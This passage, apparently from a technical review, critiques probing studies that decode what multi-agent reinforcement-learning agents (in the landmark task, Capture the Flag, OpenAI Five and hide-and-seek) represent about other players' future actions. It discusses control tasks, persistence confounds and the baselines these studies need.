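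Control tasks do not transfer easily to every game. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that their wider use is less clear. In the landmark task, positions are continuous and exact arrangements rarely recur, so a researcher would first have to group similar arrangements.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to sequences. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position still predicts success. All 50 main probes beat this second control,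 by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on the other. A game study that pools many time steps into one probe could similarly shuffle destinations within each time step.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word a fixed random label. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model memorises each word's label. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's ability. A representation that keeps words easy to tell apart also makes random labels easy to learn.

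Low selectivity therefore casts doubt on a probe's findings but does not refute them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count takes the probe's complexity into account, so labels that only a complicated probe can extract get a long description even if the final accuracy is high. The paper reports that this measure does not need the tuning that selectivity requires.

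Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower part-of-speech accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because the word's identity is still easy to read from it. The same doubt applies to the landmark agents. Matiisen and colleagues suppose that the second layer loses information about partners because it mainly represents the agent's own action. Another possibility is that the first layer keeps the positions in a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

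### The case for and against non-linear probes

A linear probe can recover only information that a weighted sum of activations can express. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this limit when they trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. Their simplest probe for this task was right 89.0% of the time, while probes with one and two hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9%. They concluded that the simplest probe could not recover some information about sentence structure.

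But the larger probes may have learned much of this task themselves, since their selectivity on it was close to zero, at −0.7 and 1.9 points. Only some kinds of regularisation help. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training, was the most popular method but did not reliably make larger probes more selective. For parts of speech, shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. A linear probe was still the most selective, at 33.0 points. Hewitt and Liang also warn that closing the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual aim of regularisation, is not enough to make a probe selective.

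Bush and colleagues' results show that, in a game, enlarging the probes can help the baseline more than the probe on the agent's activations. Their smallest probes used the activations at one square, and larger ones used a 3-by-3 patch around it. For the direction "up", the larger patch raised the F1 of the probe on the agent's last layer only from 0.84 to 0.87, but raised that of the baseline, a probe on the observation, from zero to 0.33. Both probes were linear, and the baseline gained more from the larger patch because the agent had already combined information from several squares. If a researcher enlarges only the probe on the hidden state, the comparison with the baseline becomes unfair.

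A sensible design fits a linear probe and then a small non-linear one, both to the agent's activations and to every baseline. If only the non-linear probe shows a gain, that gain is hard to credit to the agent unless the same probe fails on the observation. For the landmark agents, a small non-linear probe on the 14 inputs would be particularly useful because it could compute the distances that the linear readout could not. If it matched the readout from the first layer, this would mean that the layer puts distances into a convenient form, which is a weaker claim than that the agent predicts its partners' actions.

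### What decoding at the first step means

The first-layer readouts beat chance at the first time step, before the agents could observe one another's actions. The network has no memory, so it could carry information about its partners from earlier episodes only in its weights. Any information specific to the current episode had to come from the starting layout.

A likely explanation, given in the journal version, is that each agent tends to go to the nearest landmark. A readout can then predict a partner's destination from which landmark is closest to that partner. This is a forecast, since the label lies 24 steps in the future, but it requires only the partner's distances to the three landmarks and no inference from its behaviour. The rise in accuracy during the episode can also be explained by distance, since partners get closer to their landmarks. At the last step, the label describes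 the present, so the readout is no longer making a forecast.

Successful decoding at the first step is suspicious in some games but not others. In the corridor game, B's goal is random, so A can know nothing about it at the start. The post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a macro F1 of 0.344 at step 0, which is chance for three corridors, and 0.903 by step 5. A clearly higher score at step 0 would have suggested a data leak or biased goals. By step 5, B's position may reveal its corridor, so the later score still needs an observation baseline, which the post does not provide.

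For the landmark task, the natural extra baseline is the rule that each partner goes to its nearest landmark. Matiisen and colleagues do not report how often that rule is right. A stronger test would score the readouts only on episodes where a partner ended up somewhere else, for instance because another agent was closer to that partner's nearest landmark. If a readout still predicted the right destination in those episodes, that would show that the first layer represents something about how the three agents divide the landmarks among themselves. If it predicted the nearest landmark instead, distance alone would explain its success on the other episodes.

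Decoding accuracy stayed below 100% even at the last step. The journal version suggests that this is because an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, since which partner takes which of the other two makes no difference to its choice.

### Partners that always take the same landmark

Matiisen and colleagues also tested how the agents coped with unfamiliar partners. They paired each of the original, unshuffled agents with two simple programs that always went straight to fixed landmarks, so the trained agent only had to take the one left free. The table shows results from one training run, and those from the other runs were similar. In each cell, the first number is how often the agent took that landmark when it and its usual partners covered all three. The second is how often all three were covered when that landmark was the free one.

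| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

With their usual partners, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With fixed partners, success rose to between 65% and 78% when the free landmark was an agent's favourite, because the partners always did their part, but fell to 2–3% when it was the agent's least favourite. The original agents had largely settled during training which agent goes to which landmark, so they could often coordinate without predicting each other's actions.

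Averaged over five training runs, agents trained with shuffling covered all the landmarks in 43.0% of episodes with their usual partners and in 40.4% with fixed ones. The unshuffled agents dropped from 55.2% to 31.0%. So the agents whose hidden states gave the 50–70% decoding scores did adjust to unfamiliar partners. This is equally consistent with using information about where their partners are going and with a simpler habit of avoiding a landmark that already has an agent near it.

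The decoding scores come from episodes with familiar partners, and Matiisen and colleagues do not report whether the same readouts could predict where the fixed partners would go. They also did not edit the first layer to represent a partner going to landmark 1 and check whether the agent then chose another landmark, so the study does not test whether the agents act on the decoded information.

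## Decoding past, present and future events in Capture the Flag

Unlike the landmark agents, the Capture the Flag agents have a memory. Jaderberg and colleagues fitted 200 probes covering the recent past, the present and the near future of the game. Some of these probes concern other players, but the text of the study gives no score for a probe about what a teammate or opponent will do next. Its most detailed results are about who has the flags.

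A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, and scores by carrying it home while its own team's flag is safe at base. If an opponent tags the carrier, the carrier is sent back to its own base and the flag drops to the ground. A dropped flag is called "stray", and it returns home when a player from the team that owns it touches it, unless a player from the other team picks it up first. The agents trained in two-against-two matches with players of similar skill from the population of 30.

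### What the agent's training already encourages

The agent, FTW (short for "For The Win"), receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels 15 times a second. Two recurrent networks process these images. The fast one updates at every step, and the slow one updates every 5 to 20 steps, an interval that training adjusts. The probes take the activations of both networks as input.

The slow network also predicts an internal variable that the fast network computes and that the agent's actions depend on. Training penalises the agent when the prediction and the variable diverge. The training objective therefore encourages a short forecast of the agent's own internal variable, not of another player's move.

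The agent also has a reason to anticipate other players, because it uses the same variable to estimate its future reward. Its rewards come from 13 kinds of game event, eight of which are actions by other players, such as a teammate capturing a flag or an opponent tagging the agent. An event 100 steps (nearly seven seconds) away still counts for 37% of its full value in the estimate.

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that they never explicitly trained the agents on the knowledge that the probes test. This is true of the 200 labels, but an agent's reward estimate could still help a probe. For instance, if the agent predicts that it will lose points, a probe for "the opponents will soon capture our flag" might detect that prediction even if the hidden state contains no information about which opponent will capture the flag or by what route.

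### Forty questions at five points in time

The researchers derived 40 yes/no questions from the true state of the game, which they took from the game engine. They asked each question at five time offsets, from 20 frames before the hidden state to 20 frames after it, which gives the 200 labels. Three examples in the text are whether the agent is carrying the flag, whether its teammate was recently in view, and whether the agent is about to enter the other team's base. The last example is about the agent's own future rather than a teammate's or opponent's.

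For each label, the team trained a logistic regression on 4.5 million game situations, balanced so that rare and common answers counted equally. They measured AUC with three-fold cross-validation, keeping each episode within a single fold. They also probed an untrained copy of the network, the agent at several stages of training, and an agent trained through self-play with hand-set rewards for game events.

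The paper does not define "frame". The game runs at 60 frames a second, but the agent acts only 15 times a second, repeating each action for four game frames. The furthest horizon, 20 frames, is therefore 1.33 seconds if a frame is an agent step, or 0.33 seconds if it is a game frame. Agent steps seem more likely, because a match has 4,500 of them and 4.5 million situations would then be exactly 1,000 matches.

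Jaderberg and colleagues say that the agent has "knowledge" of something when a linear probe can decode it accurately enough. They report that the hidden state encodes the past particularly well. For example, the probe on FTW decoded the state in which both flags are stray with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for the self-play agent. These numbers come from the study's 2018 preprint, which Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

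The 21-point gap is hard to attribute to any one cause. The self-play agent had a single recurrent network and no external memory, it trained only against itself, and its rewards were fixed, whereas FTW's evolved during training. The result does suggest that FTW keeps a better record of the flags. An agent can read the flags' present status from the screen, but it has to remember their past status.

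Information about the flags helps predict what other players will do. A teammate carrying a flag, for example, will probably head home. But the hidden state could encode that the teammate has the flag without encoding the prediction that it will head home.

### When the present gives away the future

Even a high score on a future question about a teammate could come from knowledge of the present, because flag possession changes slowly. Suppose that a carry lasts 150 steps on average, or ten seconds, and is equally likely to end at any step. The chance that a carrier still has the flag 20 steps later is

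(1 − 1/150)^20 ≈ 0.87.

If "20 frames" means game frames, only five agent steps pass and the chance is 97%. A probe that detects who has the flag now can therefore predict well who will have it next.

To see what this does to AUC, suppose also that the teammate has the flag a fifth of the time. In 10,000 invented moments, the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Teammate has the flag 20 steps later | Teammate does not |
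|---|---|---|
| Teammate has the flag now | 1,750 | 250 |
| Teammate does not have it now | 250 | 7,750 |

A probe that detects only the present state gives a high score to 1,750 of the 2,000 moments that lead to possession, and to only 250 of the 8,000 that don't. Its AUC is 0.92 and its accuracy is 95%, even though it has no information about what the teammate will do. This persistence confound can affect any label that changes slowly compared with the horizon, including which room a player is in and whether a player is waiting to re-enter the game.

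An untrained network is a poor baseline for testing whether an agent represents future events. A trained network can easily beat it by encoding the present more clearly, because the game's state tends to persist and so the present helps predict the future. The relevant baseline is a predictor that receives the true present state from the game engine.

Persistence helps predict the past as much as the future. In the table, the teammate had the flag 20 steps earlier in 1,750 of the 2,000 moments in which it has the flag. A predictor that knows only the present would therefore score the same at −20 as at +20. If a probe on the agent does better at −20 than at +20, the difference cannot come from persistence alone and probably reflects memory.

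A researcher can fix this by scoring the probe on changes of state. Among the 8,000 moments when the teammate does not have the flag, the test is whether the probe picks out the 250 that lead to possession. A probe that detects only current possession gives all 8,000 the same score, so its AUC falls to 0.5. The 2,000 moments when the teammate has the flag need a separate test of whether the probe picks out the moments just before possession ends.

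The test has to include moments in which the state doesn't change as well as the 500 in which it does. In those 500 moments the future is always the opposite of the present, so a new probe fitted only to them could score 100% by detecting the present state and reversing it.

Even a good score on changes should be compared with another baseline. A teammate who will pick up the flag within 1.33 seconds is already close to it, so the probe might be decoding the teammate's position. A researcher could give a baseline probe the teammate's distance from the flag and current direction of movement, then measure how much adding the agent's hidden state improves the predictions. This test would be most informative at moments when a teammate near the flag sometimes takes it and sometimes turns away to chase an opponent.

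The ends of carries have a different problem, because a carry can end when the carrier scores or when an opponent tags it. A probe for "my teammate will lose the flag" therefore mixes predictions about the teammate with predictions about the opponents. The 13 reward events are cleaner labels, because they separate a teammate's captures, pickups and returns from those of the opponents. The text reports no scores on changes of state for either kind of label.

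### A neuron for "my teammate has the flag"

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that track one fact about the game. They recorded 100 matches against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium skill, and fitted a decision tree with one split. Fitting selects one neuron and one threshold, and the tree predicts "yes" or "no" depending on which side of the threshold the neuron's activation falls.

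The tree-building algorithm tries the available neurons and thresholds and keeps the split with the lowest Gini impurity, averaged over the two resulting groups and weighted by their size. For a group of moments in which a share p has the label "yes", the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is zero if all the labels are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. The team called a neuron distinctly selective if this one split gave the right label at more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps.

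One neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. FTW had four highly selective neurons, and the self-play agent had two. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a blog post about the work, mentions another neuron that activates when an opponent takes the agent's flag.

Both neurons track the present. The researchers examined a similar neuron, for whether an opponent holds a flag, by measuring which pixels most affected its activation. At first these were the pixels showing the opponent with the flag, and two steps later the pixels showing both opponents. After another two steps, when someone had tagged the carrier and the flag had returned to its base, the neuron was most sensitive to the on-screen information. This is consistent with a neuron that combines whatever current evidence is available about the flag.

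The 97% threshold is also easier to reach when the label is rare. If the teammate has the flag a fifth of the time, always answering "no" is right 80% of the time. A neuron that activates only while the teammate has the flag, but is inactive for 15% of that time, would reach 97%. With the invented numbers from the table, the same neuron would also be about 93% accurate on whether the teammate has the flag 20 steps later. A researcher who tested it only on the future label could easily mistake it for a neuron that predicts what the teammate will do.

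### Teammates came late in training

Jaderberg and colleagues probed the agent at several stages of training to see when each kind of information became decodable. Over about 450,000 training matches, the agent first learned about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. The researchers describe the early flag knowledge as immediately useful, which suggests why it came first, since an agent that cannot yet find a flag has little use for information about its teammate.

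Whether the teammate had the flag was decodable after about 45,000 matches, but the information was spread over many neurons. The single neuron selective for it appeared at around 200,000 matches. A linear probe could succeed at both stages because it can add up weak signals from many neurons, so the second stage only concentrated information that was already present.

The agents' behaviour changed over the same period. To classify it, the researchers cut matches into two-second segments and described every step of a segment with 56 yes/no features, such as which room the agent was in and whether its teammate was visible. A neural network compressed each segment into a short vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 32 groups. In one group, the agent followed a teammate. This behaviour became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Agents defended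 their home base more towards the end.

An agent can follow a teammate by keeping it in view, without predicting where it will go, so the following behaviour may not depend on the teammate neuron, even though both appeared around the middle of training. Similarly, an agent that waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear may expect its teammate to score, or it may only have learned to stay near an empty flag stand.

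In a simpler game without opponents, pairs of FTW agents captured 37 flags per match on average, compared with 23 for a version without the slow network and 9 for the self-play agent. The researchers treat this as a measure of how well the agents cooperate while navigating an unfamiliar map. Agents could cooperate better by predicting a partner's route, but also by navigating better or by having habits that work well with a copy of themselves.

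### Which labels would test for prediction

None of the probes reported in the study is trained to predict a teammate's next action. The agent acts 15 times a second, each time choosing from 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, moving, sidestepping, tagging and jumping. Single actions would be even noisier labels than single steps in a gridworld.

The 32 behaviour groups would make a better target. A researcher could label each of agent A's hidden states with the group that its teammate's next two seconds fall into, and then score the probe only at moments when the teammate is about to switch to a different group. This would test whether A predicts its teammate's behaviour without requiring it to predict every turn and sidestep.

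The agents with delayed vision described in the blog post would be a useful comparison. They saw the game 267 milliseconds (four agent steps) late, and strong human players still won only 21% of matches against them. To aim, these agents have to predict where an opponent will be from where it was four steps earlier. If training under the delay leads agents to represent opponents' movements in advance, probes for an opponent's position should beat a simple extrapolation of its movement by more in these agents than in ordinary ones. The post gives no probe scores for them.

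Jaderberg and colleagues did not test whether the decoded information affects what the agent does. Their pixel analysis measures how sensitive the agent's policy, its reward estimate and some of its neurons are to parts of the image, so it provides evidence about which inputs matter. To find out whether the teammate neuron influences behavior, they would have had to change its activation during play and observe the agent's next moves.

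### Longer forecasts in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to invade each other's base, and a match takes about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five controls a team with five recurrent networks, one for each character. It learned by playing against current and past versions of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, so it could beat many opponents it had never trained against.

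Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for information about the future in these networks. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, a far longer horizon than in Capture the Flag. Most of their targets, however, concern the player whose hidden state they decode:

| Decoding target | Whose future it describes |
|---|---|
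| The player reaches a place on the map | The player's own |
| The player destroys a tower | The player's own |
| Gold, and wealth relative to teammates | Mostly the player's own |
| Kills and deaths | The player's and the opponents' together |
| The enemy team destroys an allied building | Mostly the opponents' |

The researchers could draw the predictions for all five characters on one map and see a coordinated attack forming. But each character's prediction was decoded from its own hidden state. Testing whether characters predict their teammates' actions would require decoding one character's destination from another character's network, which the researchers did not report doing.

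The enemy-building target comes closest to a future action of the opponents, but it also depends on whether the agent's own team defends the building.

For such milestones, the training label at step t was

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t),

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1 − 1/900. The label rises towards 1 as the event approaches. One step is about 0.13 seconds, so the label is about 0.78 if the event is 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90. Training used slices of only 34 seconds. When an event lay beyond the end of a slice, the label came from the decoder's own prediction at that point, discounted back to the current step.

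This design combines probability and timing in one number. An output of 0.47 could mean that the enemy will certainly destroy a building in 90 seconds, or that there is a 47% chance of it happening immediately and no chance later. A study of whether an agent predicts its opponents would do better to use a separate label for each time horizon, such as "within 30 seconds".

Raiman and colleagues evaluated the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. The decoders predicted the team's own objectives best after about 10,000 versions of the agent, but their predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. As in Capture the Flag, information about other players took longer to develop. The agent may have slowly learned to anticipate attacks. But if the opponents in the test games also came from later versions, they may have become more consistent and so easier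 to predict.

The decoders were also multi-layer networks rather than linear probes, so they could do some of the forecasting themselves. For example, an enemy group approaching a damaged tower will probably destroy it, and a decoder could predict this from a hidden state that contained only the group's position and the tower's health. The study compares versions of the agent but reports no decoder trained on the observations alone. Without that baseline, the enemy-building result shows that the hidden state contains information useful for predicting an attack, but not whether the agent itself had predicted the attack.

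Raiman and colleagues also give examples from two matches against OG, the reigning world champions. In one example, the decoder predicted that a character would die, but the character narrowly escaped. An agent that represented only the present could not make this error, although the error may have been the decoder's and not the agent's.

In the second match, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five's team would attack a tower in the enemy base. An enemy character then came to defend the tower, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack. The agent's apparent plan therefore changed with the opponent's behaviour, but the change came after the defender arrived, as it would if the agent had just reacted to seeing it. If the agent had foreseen the defence and planned around it, the prediction should have weakened earlier.

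## What hide-and-seek agents encode about their opponents

The hiders that Baker and colleagues trained prepare for an attack during the first 96 steps of each 240-step episode, when the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. Experienced hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the seekers can no longer move the ramps to the hiders' shelter and climb in. This looks like a prediction that the seekers would otherwise use the ramps.

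### Did the hiders predict ramp use?

The two teams' strategies developed in six phases. At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters from boxes and walls. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers started using ramps to get in, and 10 million after that, the hiders started locking the ramps. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers discovered "box surfing", in which they climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

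Training could have taught the hiders to lock ramps without teaching them to predict what the seekers would do. Once the seekers used ramps, hiders that happened to lock one stayed hidden more often, so training made locking more likely. Training can reinforce locking even when the reward comes much later, because a reward 100 steps away still counts for 82% of its value. Locking could therefore be a habit stored in the hiders' weights, without their hidden state containing any prediction about the seekers.

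The order of the phases fits this account, since each defence appeared only after the attack it stops. The hiders left boxes unlocked until the seekers had learned to surf on them. But this is weak evidence against foresight, because box surfing surprised the researchers too.

Swapping in seekers that never use ramps would not be enough to separate the two accounts. Seekers stand still during preparation, so the hiders would have no evidence that these seekers were different and would lock the ramps anyway. A better experiment would train the hiders in matches of several rounds and carry their memory over between rounds. The seekers would use ramps in half of the matches and never use them in the rest. If the hiders locked ramps in the second round only against seekers that had used them in the first, a fixed habit could not explain the difference.

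For this to work, locking a ramp must have some disadvantage for the hiders, or they would have no reason to stop. It does take time, and Baker and colleagues note that teams of one or two hiders often cannot lock every box before the preparation phase ends. The hiders might still learn a rule like "lock the ramps if these seekers have used one". But a probe on the hidden state would have something to decode, because the seekers' ramp use would differ between matches. In the original game, all the seekers at a given stage of training had the same policy.

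Some of the hiders' other strategies reduce their need to predict the seekers' movements. A closed shelter protects them from seekers coming from any direction. In a variant of the game where the hiders had to protect food, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during preparation and walled them in with boxes, so it hardly mattered where the seekers would have gone.

### Five tests without an opponent

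Baker and colleagues also tested what their agents had learned by giving them five new tasks:

| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes have to be locked |
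| Construction from Blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder |

All five tests are single-agent tasks in which the researchers set the inputs that normally describe hiders to zero, so none can show what an agent represents about an opponent's actions.

Object Counting is the only test that amounts to a probe. The researchers froze the policy network and trained a small classifier on its recurrent state to predict how many of six boxes had gone left. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three" is right 31% of the time. The baselines included a network with frozen random weights. Agents from the first phase of hide-and-seek, when the teams only ran and chased, did much better than all the baselines, but this advantage disappeared in later phases. The final agents did slightly worse than agents trained to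 explore by visiting unfamiliar states.

In the other four tests, the agents kept learning, so their scores measure how useful hide-and-seek was as a starting point. On Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction from Blueprint, hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the exploring agents and agents trained from scratch. On Shelter Construction, they reached the same final reward as agents trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly. Performance on Lock and Return rose with every phase, and agents from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first, which suggests their memory improved.

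Baker and colleagues blame the mixed results on "entangled" skill representations, meaning that training cannot easily reuse one skill without disturbing others. This explanation is a conjecture, because they did not measure entanglement directly.

Object Counting could be adapted to test whether agents predict what their opponents will do. The agent would watch a seeker disappear behind a wall, and the probe would predict which side the seeker will come out on. The seeker would need to turn back in some episodes, because otherwise the probe could succeed by decoding the seeker's last direction of movement.

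### Why the critic is the wrong network to probe

A study of these agents would have to probe the policy network, which has a recurrent layer of 256 units, rather than the critic, which receives the full game state. If a seeker hidden behind a wall is walking toward the shelter, a probe on the critic could decode where the seeker is and where it is heading, even if the hider has no information about the seeker.

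Training also encourages forecasting more directly in the critic than in the policy, because the critic learns to predict future reward, which depends on whether a seeker will see a hider. When Baker and colleagues replaced the critic's full view with only what the agent could see, the agents never got past the ramp-use phase with the same computing budget. The critic may therefore contain good predictions about the seekers, but the hider does not use the critic's activations when it chooses an action.

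### Probing whether the seeker can see the hider

*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) probed a hider for information about its opponent. One hider and one seeker move around a square arena with obstacles. The hider's network has no memory and receives a first-person image with a 120-degree field of view. The hider can move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stand still. It gets a reward of 0.001 for every step it survives and loses 1 when the seeker catches it.

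The seeker follows fixed rules and does not learn. When it sees the hider, it moves toward the hider. If it loses sight of the hider, it goes to the hider's last known position, and if the hider is not there, it visits a fixed series of points. Using a seeker with no network avoids the problem of shared weights, because the seeker has no network features that could be confused with the hider's.

After training the hider, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to features from the middle of its network. One probe predicted whether the seeker was in the hider's view. The other predicted whether the hider was in the seeker's view, which the researchers call self-visibility. They trained seven versions of the hider, changing its speed, its reward, the seeker's behaviour or the map. Two versions earned an extra reward for staying out of the seeker's sight. The "random seeker" visits random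 places until it sees the hider. The table shows the scores of untrained networks in brackets.

| Version | Average steps survived (of 1,000) | Probe accuracy: seeker in view | Probe accuracy: self-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hider | 526 | 89.7% (72.9%) | 77.9% (60.2%) |
| Basic game | 500 | 90.8% (76.8%) | 75.2% (64.4%) |
| Faster hider, visibility reward | 406 | 78.1% (72.2%) | 63.2% (60.0%) |
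| Random seeker and random maps | 291 | 95.9% (79.1%) | 95.0% (71.2%) |
| Random seeker | 277 | 96.4% (77.8%) | 94.6% (64.9%) |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 95.8% (77.5%) | 94.9% (66.2%) |
| Slower hider | 73 | 83.5% (78.3%) | 81.1% (68.9%) |

Every trained network scored higher than its untrained counterpart on both labels. Training raised the self-visibility score by about 11 points in the basic game and about 30 with a random seeker. It made self-visibility easier to decode even in versions without a visibility reward, where the networks received no direct signal about it.

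The scores are harder to compare between versions because the hiders behave differently and see different images. In the basic game, the hider tends to turn its back on the seeker and run. The seeker can then see the hider, but the hider's image does not contain the seeker, and without memory the network can only guess from the surroundings. The basic hider's lower score may therefore come from harder images rather than worse features. The untrained scores range from 60% to 71%, which also suggests that the task was not equally hard in every version. Running all seven networks on the same images would remove this difference.

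The two labels also overlap. If the hider can see the seeker, nothing stands between them, so whether the seeker can see the hider depends mainly on which way the seeker is facing. A probe for self-visibility could get part of its score just by detecting the seeker. Scoring the probe only on images that contain the seeker would test whether the features also encode the seeker's viewpoint.

### Do weaker hiders learn better features?

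Chen and colleagues conclude that moderate weakness makes a hider learn better features. A strong hider can survive by reacting late and running away, while a very weak one is caught too quickly to learn much. Their evidence is a seven-point plot of self-visibility accuracy against survival time, to which they fitted a parabola. Accuracy was highest for hiders with intermediate survival times.

Seven points are few for such a curve. In the three versions at its peak, the hiders are not weaker and move at the same speed as in the basic game. These versions changed the seeker, the maps or the reward, and one of them rewarded the same property that the probe decodes.

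The results are less clear for the versions that differ only in the hider's speed. The slower hider had a higher self-visibility score than the faster one, 81.1% against 77.9%. But its untrained network also scored higher, so training added 12 points for the slower hider and 18 for the faster one. Both gains are larger than the 11 points in the basic game. The slower hider also survived for only 73 steps on average, compared with 46 for a hider that acted at random, so it may have been too weak to count as moderately weak.

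The seeker's unpredictability may better explain the strongest results. If the seeker follows a fixed routine on a fixed map, the hider can learn an escape route that works without paying much attention to where the seeker is looking. Against a random seeker, the hider has to get that information from the image. This would match the Overcooked result, where partner traits were easier to decode from agents that had trained with many partners. Researchers could separate the effects of unpredictability and weakness by training slow, medium and fast hiders against both kinds of seeker.

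### Perception or prediction?

Self-visibility, or whether the seeker can currently see the hider, nearly determines the seeker's next move, because the seeker moves toward any hider it sees. A probe that decodes self-visibility with 94.6% accuracy could therefore predict nearly as accurately whether the seeker is about to chase the hider. Chen and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the seeker's rule. Self-visibility matches chasing most closely for the random seeker, because the ordinary seeker may also approach a hider it has lost sight of.

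Even so, the hider's network might encode only that the seeker is facing the hider and that no obstacle stands between them, without predicting the chase. The researcher, who knows the seeker's rule, would then be inferring the chase from the fact that the seeker can see the hider.

The experiment has to separate being seen from being chased to tell perception from prediction. A researcher could train a hider with memory against two kinds of seeker that look the same. One kind chases the hider on sight, and the other sees it and keeps going. Each seeker would keep its habit for several encounters. Suppose that in 1,000 moments when the seeker can see the hider, it goes on to chase in 500. A probe that detects only visibility would give the same answer every time and be right in 500 cases. If a probe on the hider's hidden state does better, the state must contain information about this seeker's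 habit or its next move. The researcher should still compare that score with the score of a probe on recent observations, because the seeker may already have begun to turn.

Another test uses the original seeker and, as with flag possession, scores the probe on changes of state. Among the moments when the seeker cannot see the hider, the probe has to pick out those where the seeker will see it within a second. The baseline should include the seeker's position and direction, which can help predict this, and the hider's own plan, because a hider about to step out from behind an obstacle will cause the change itself.

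An agent's behaviour can also hint at what it encodes about a moving opponent. In *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies*, Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues (2023) trained simulated pursuers to catch an evader that weaves along a regular path. One pursuer was given just the evader's present relative position and could only trail behind it. A second, which also remembered past positions, did better but still struggled to work out where the evader was heading. A third had the same recurrent architecture as the second but was also trained with the evader's future path as a target. It learned to intercept the evader, and its training converged ten times faster than the second's.

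Interception is better evidence of prediction than chasing, because the pursuer goes to a place the evader has not reached yet. It is not conclusive, because a pursuer can intercept an evader moving in a straight line by keeping it at a constant angle, without computing where they will meet. A sudden change in the evader's path would not distinguish a pursuer that predicts from one that keeps a constant angle, since both would have to correct their course. The comparison also suggests that memory and reward alone may not produce a good forecast, even in a game where one would clearly help.

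A hider can learn such forecasts when it is trained to make them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, trained a small wheeled robot to predict where the seeker would be and what it would see up to 100 steps later, or about 25 seconds. The predictor receives the hider's current view and a route the hider might take, because the seeker's movements depend on where the hider goes. A second network estimates whether the seeker would catch the hider, and was right in 88.4% of cases when it used the predicted views. The robot uses these estimates to compare possible destinations and pick a safe one. This shows that a scripted seeker's movements are predictable from what a hider can see, but not that a hider trained only to survive learns to predict them. Testing a probe of such a hider's network on the same views and routes would allow a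 direct comparison.

### Agents with memory and more recent work

Chen and colleagues attribute many of the *Visual Hide and Seek* hider's failures to its lack of memory. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019), Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues trained agents with memory to play Cache, in which one agent hides an object in a room and another looks for it. Linear probes on the recurrent state predicted whether an object was inside or behind another one (71.5% accuracy), where an object was after it had gone out of sight (64%), and whether the previous view contained more free space (84.9%). None of these probes predicted what the opponent would do.

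Weihs and colleagues built a forecast of the seeker into the Cache hider. Before choosing a hiding place, the hider uses its internal map to simulate a seeker's search and counts how many steps the search takes. They added this simulation because they saw little evidence that standard recurrent networks could do such reasoning on their own.

The seekers' behaviour weakly suggests that they learned where to expect hidden objects. Seekers trained for a million episodes were very slightly worse than untrained ones at finding objects that an untrained hider had left near its starting point. The researchers suggest that the trained seekers had learned not to expect such an obvious hiding place. If so, the expectation was wrong for this hider, which would make sense if it came from the weights and not from evidence about who had hidden the object.

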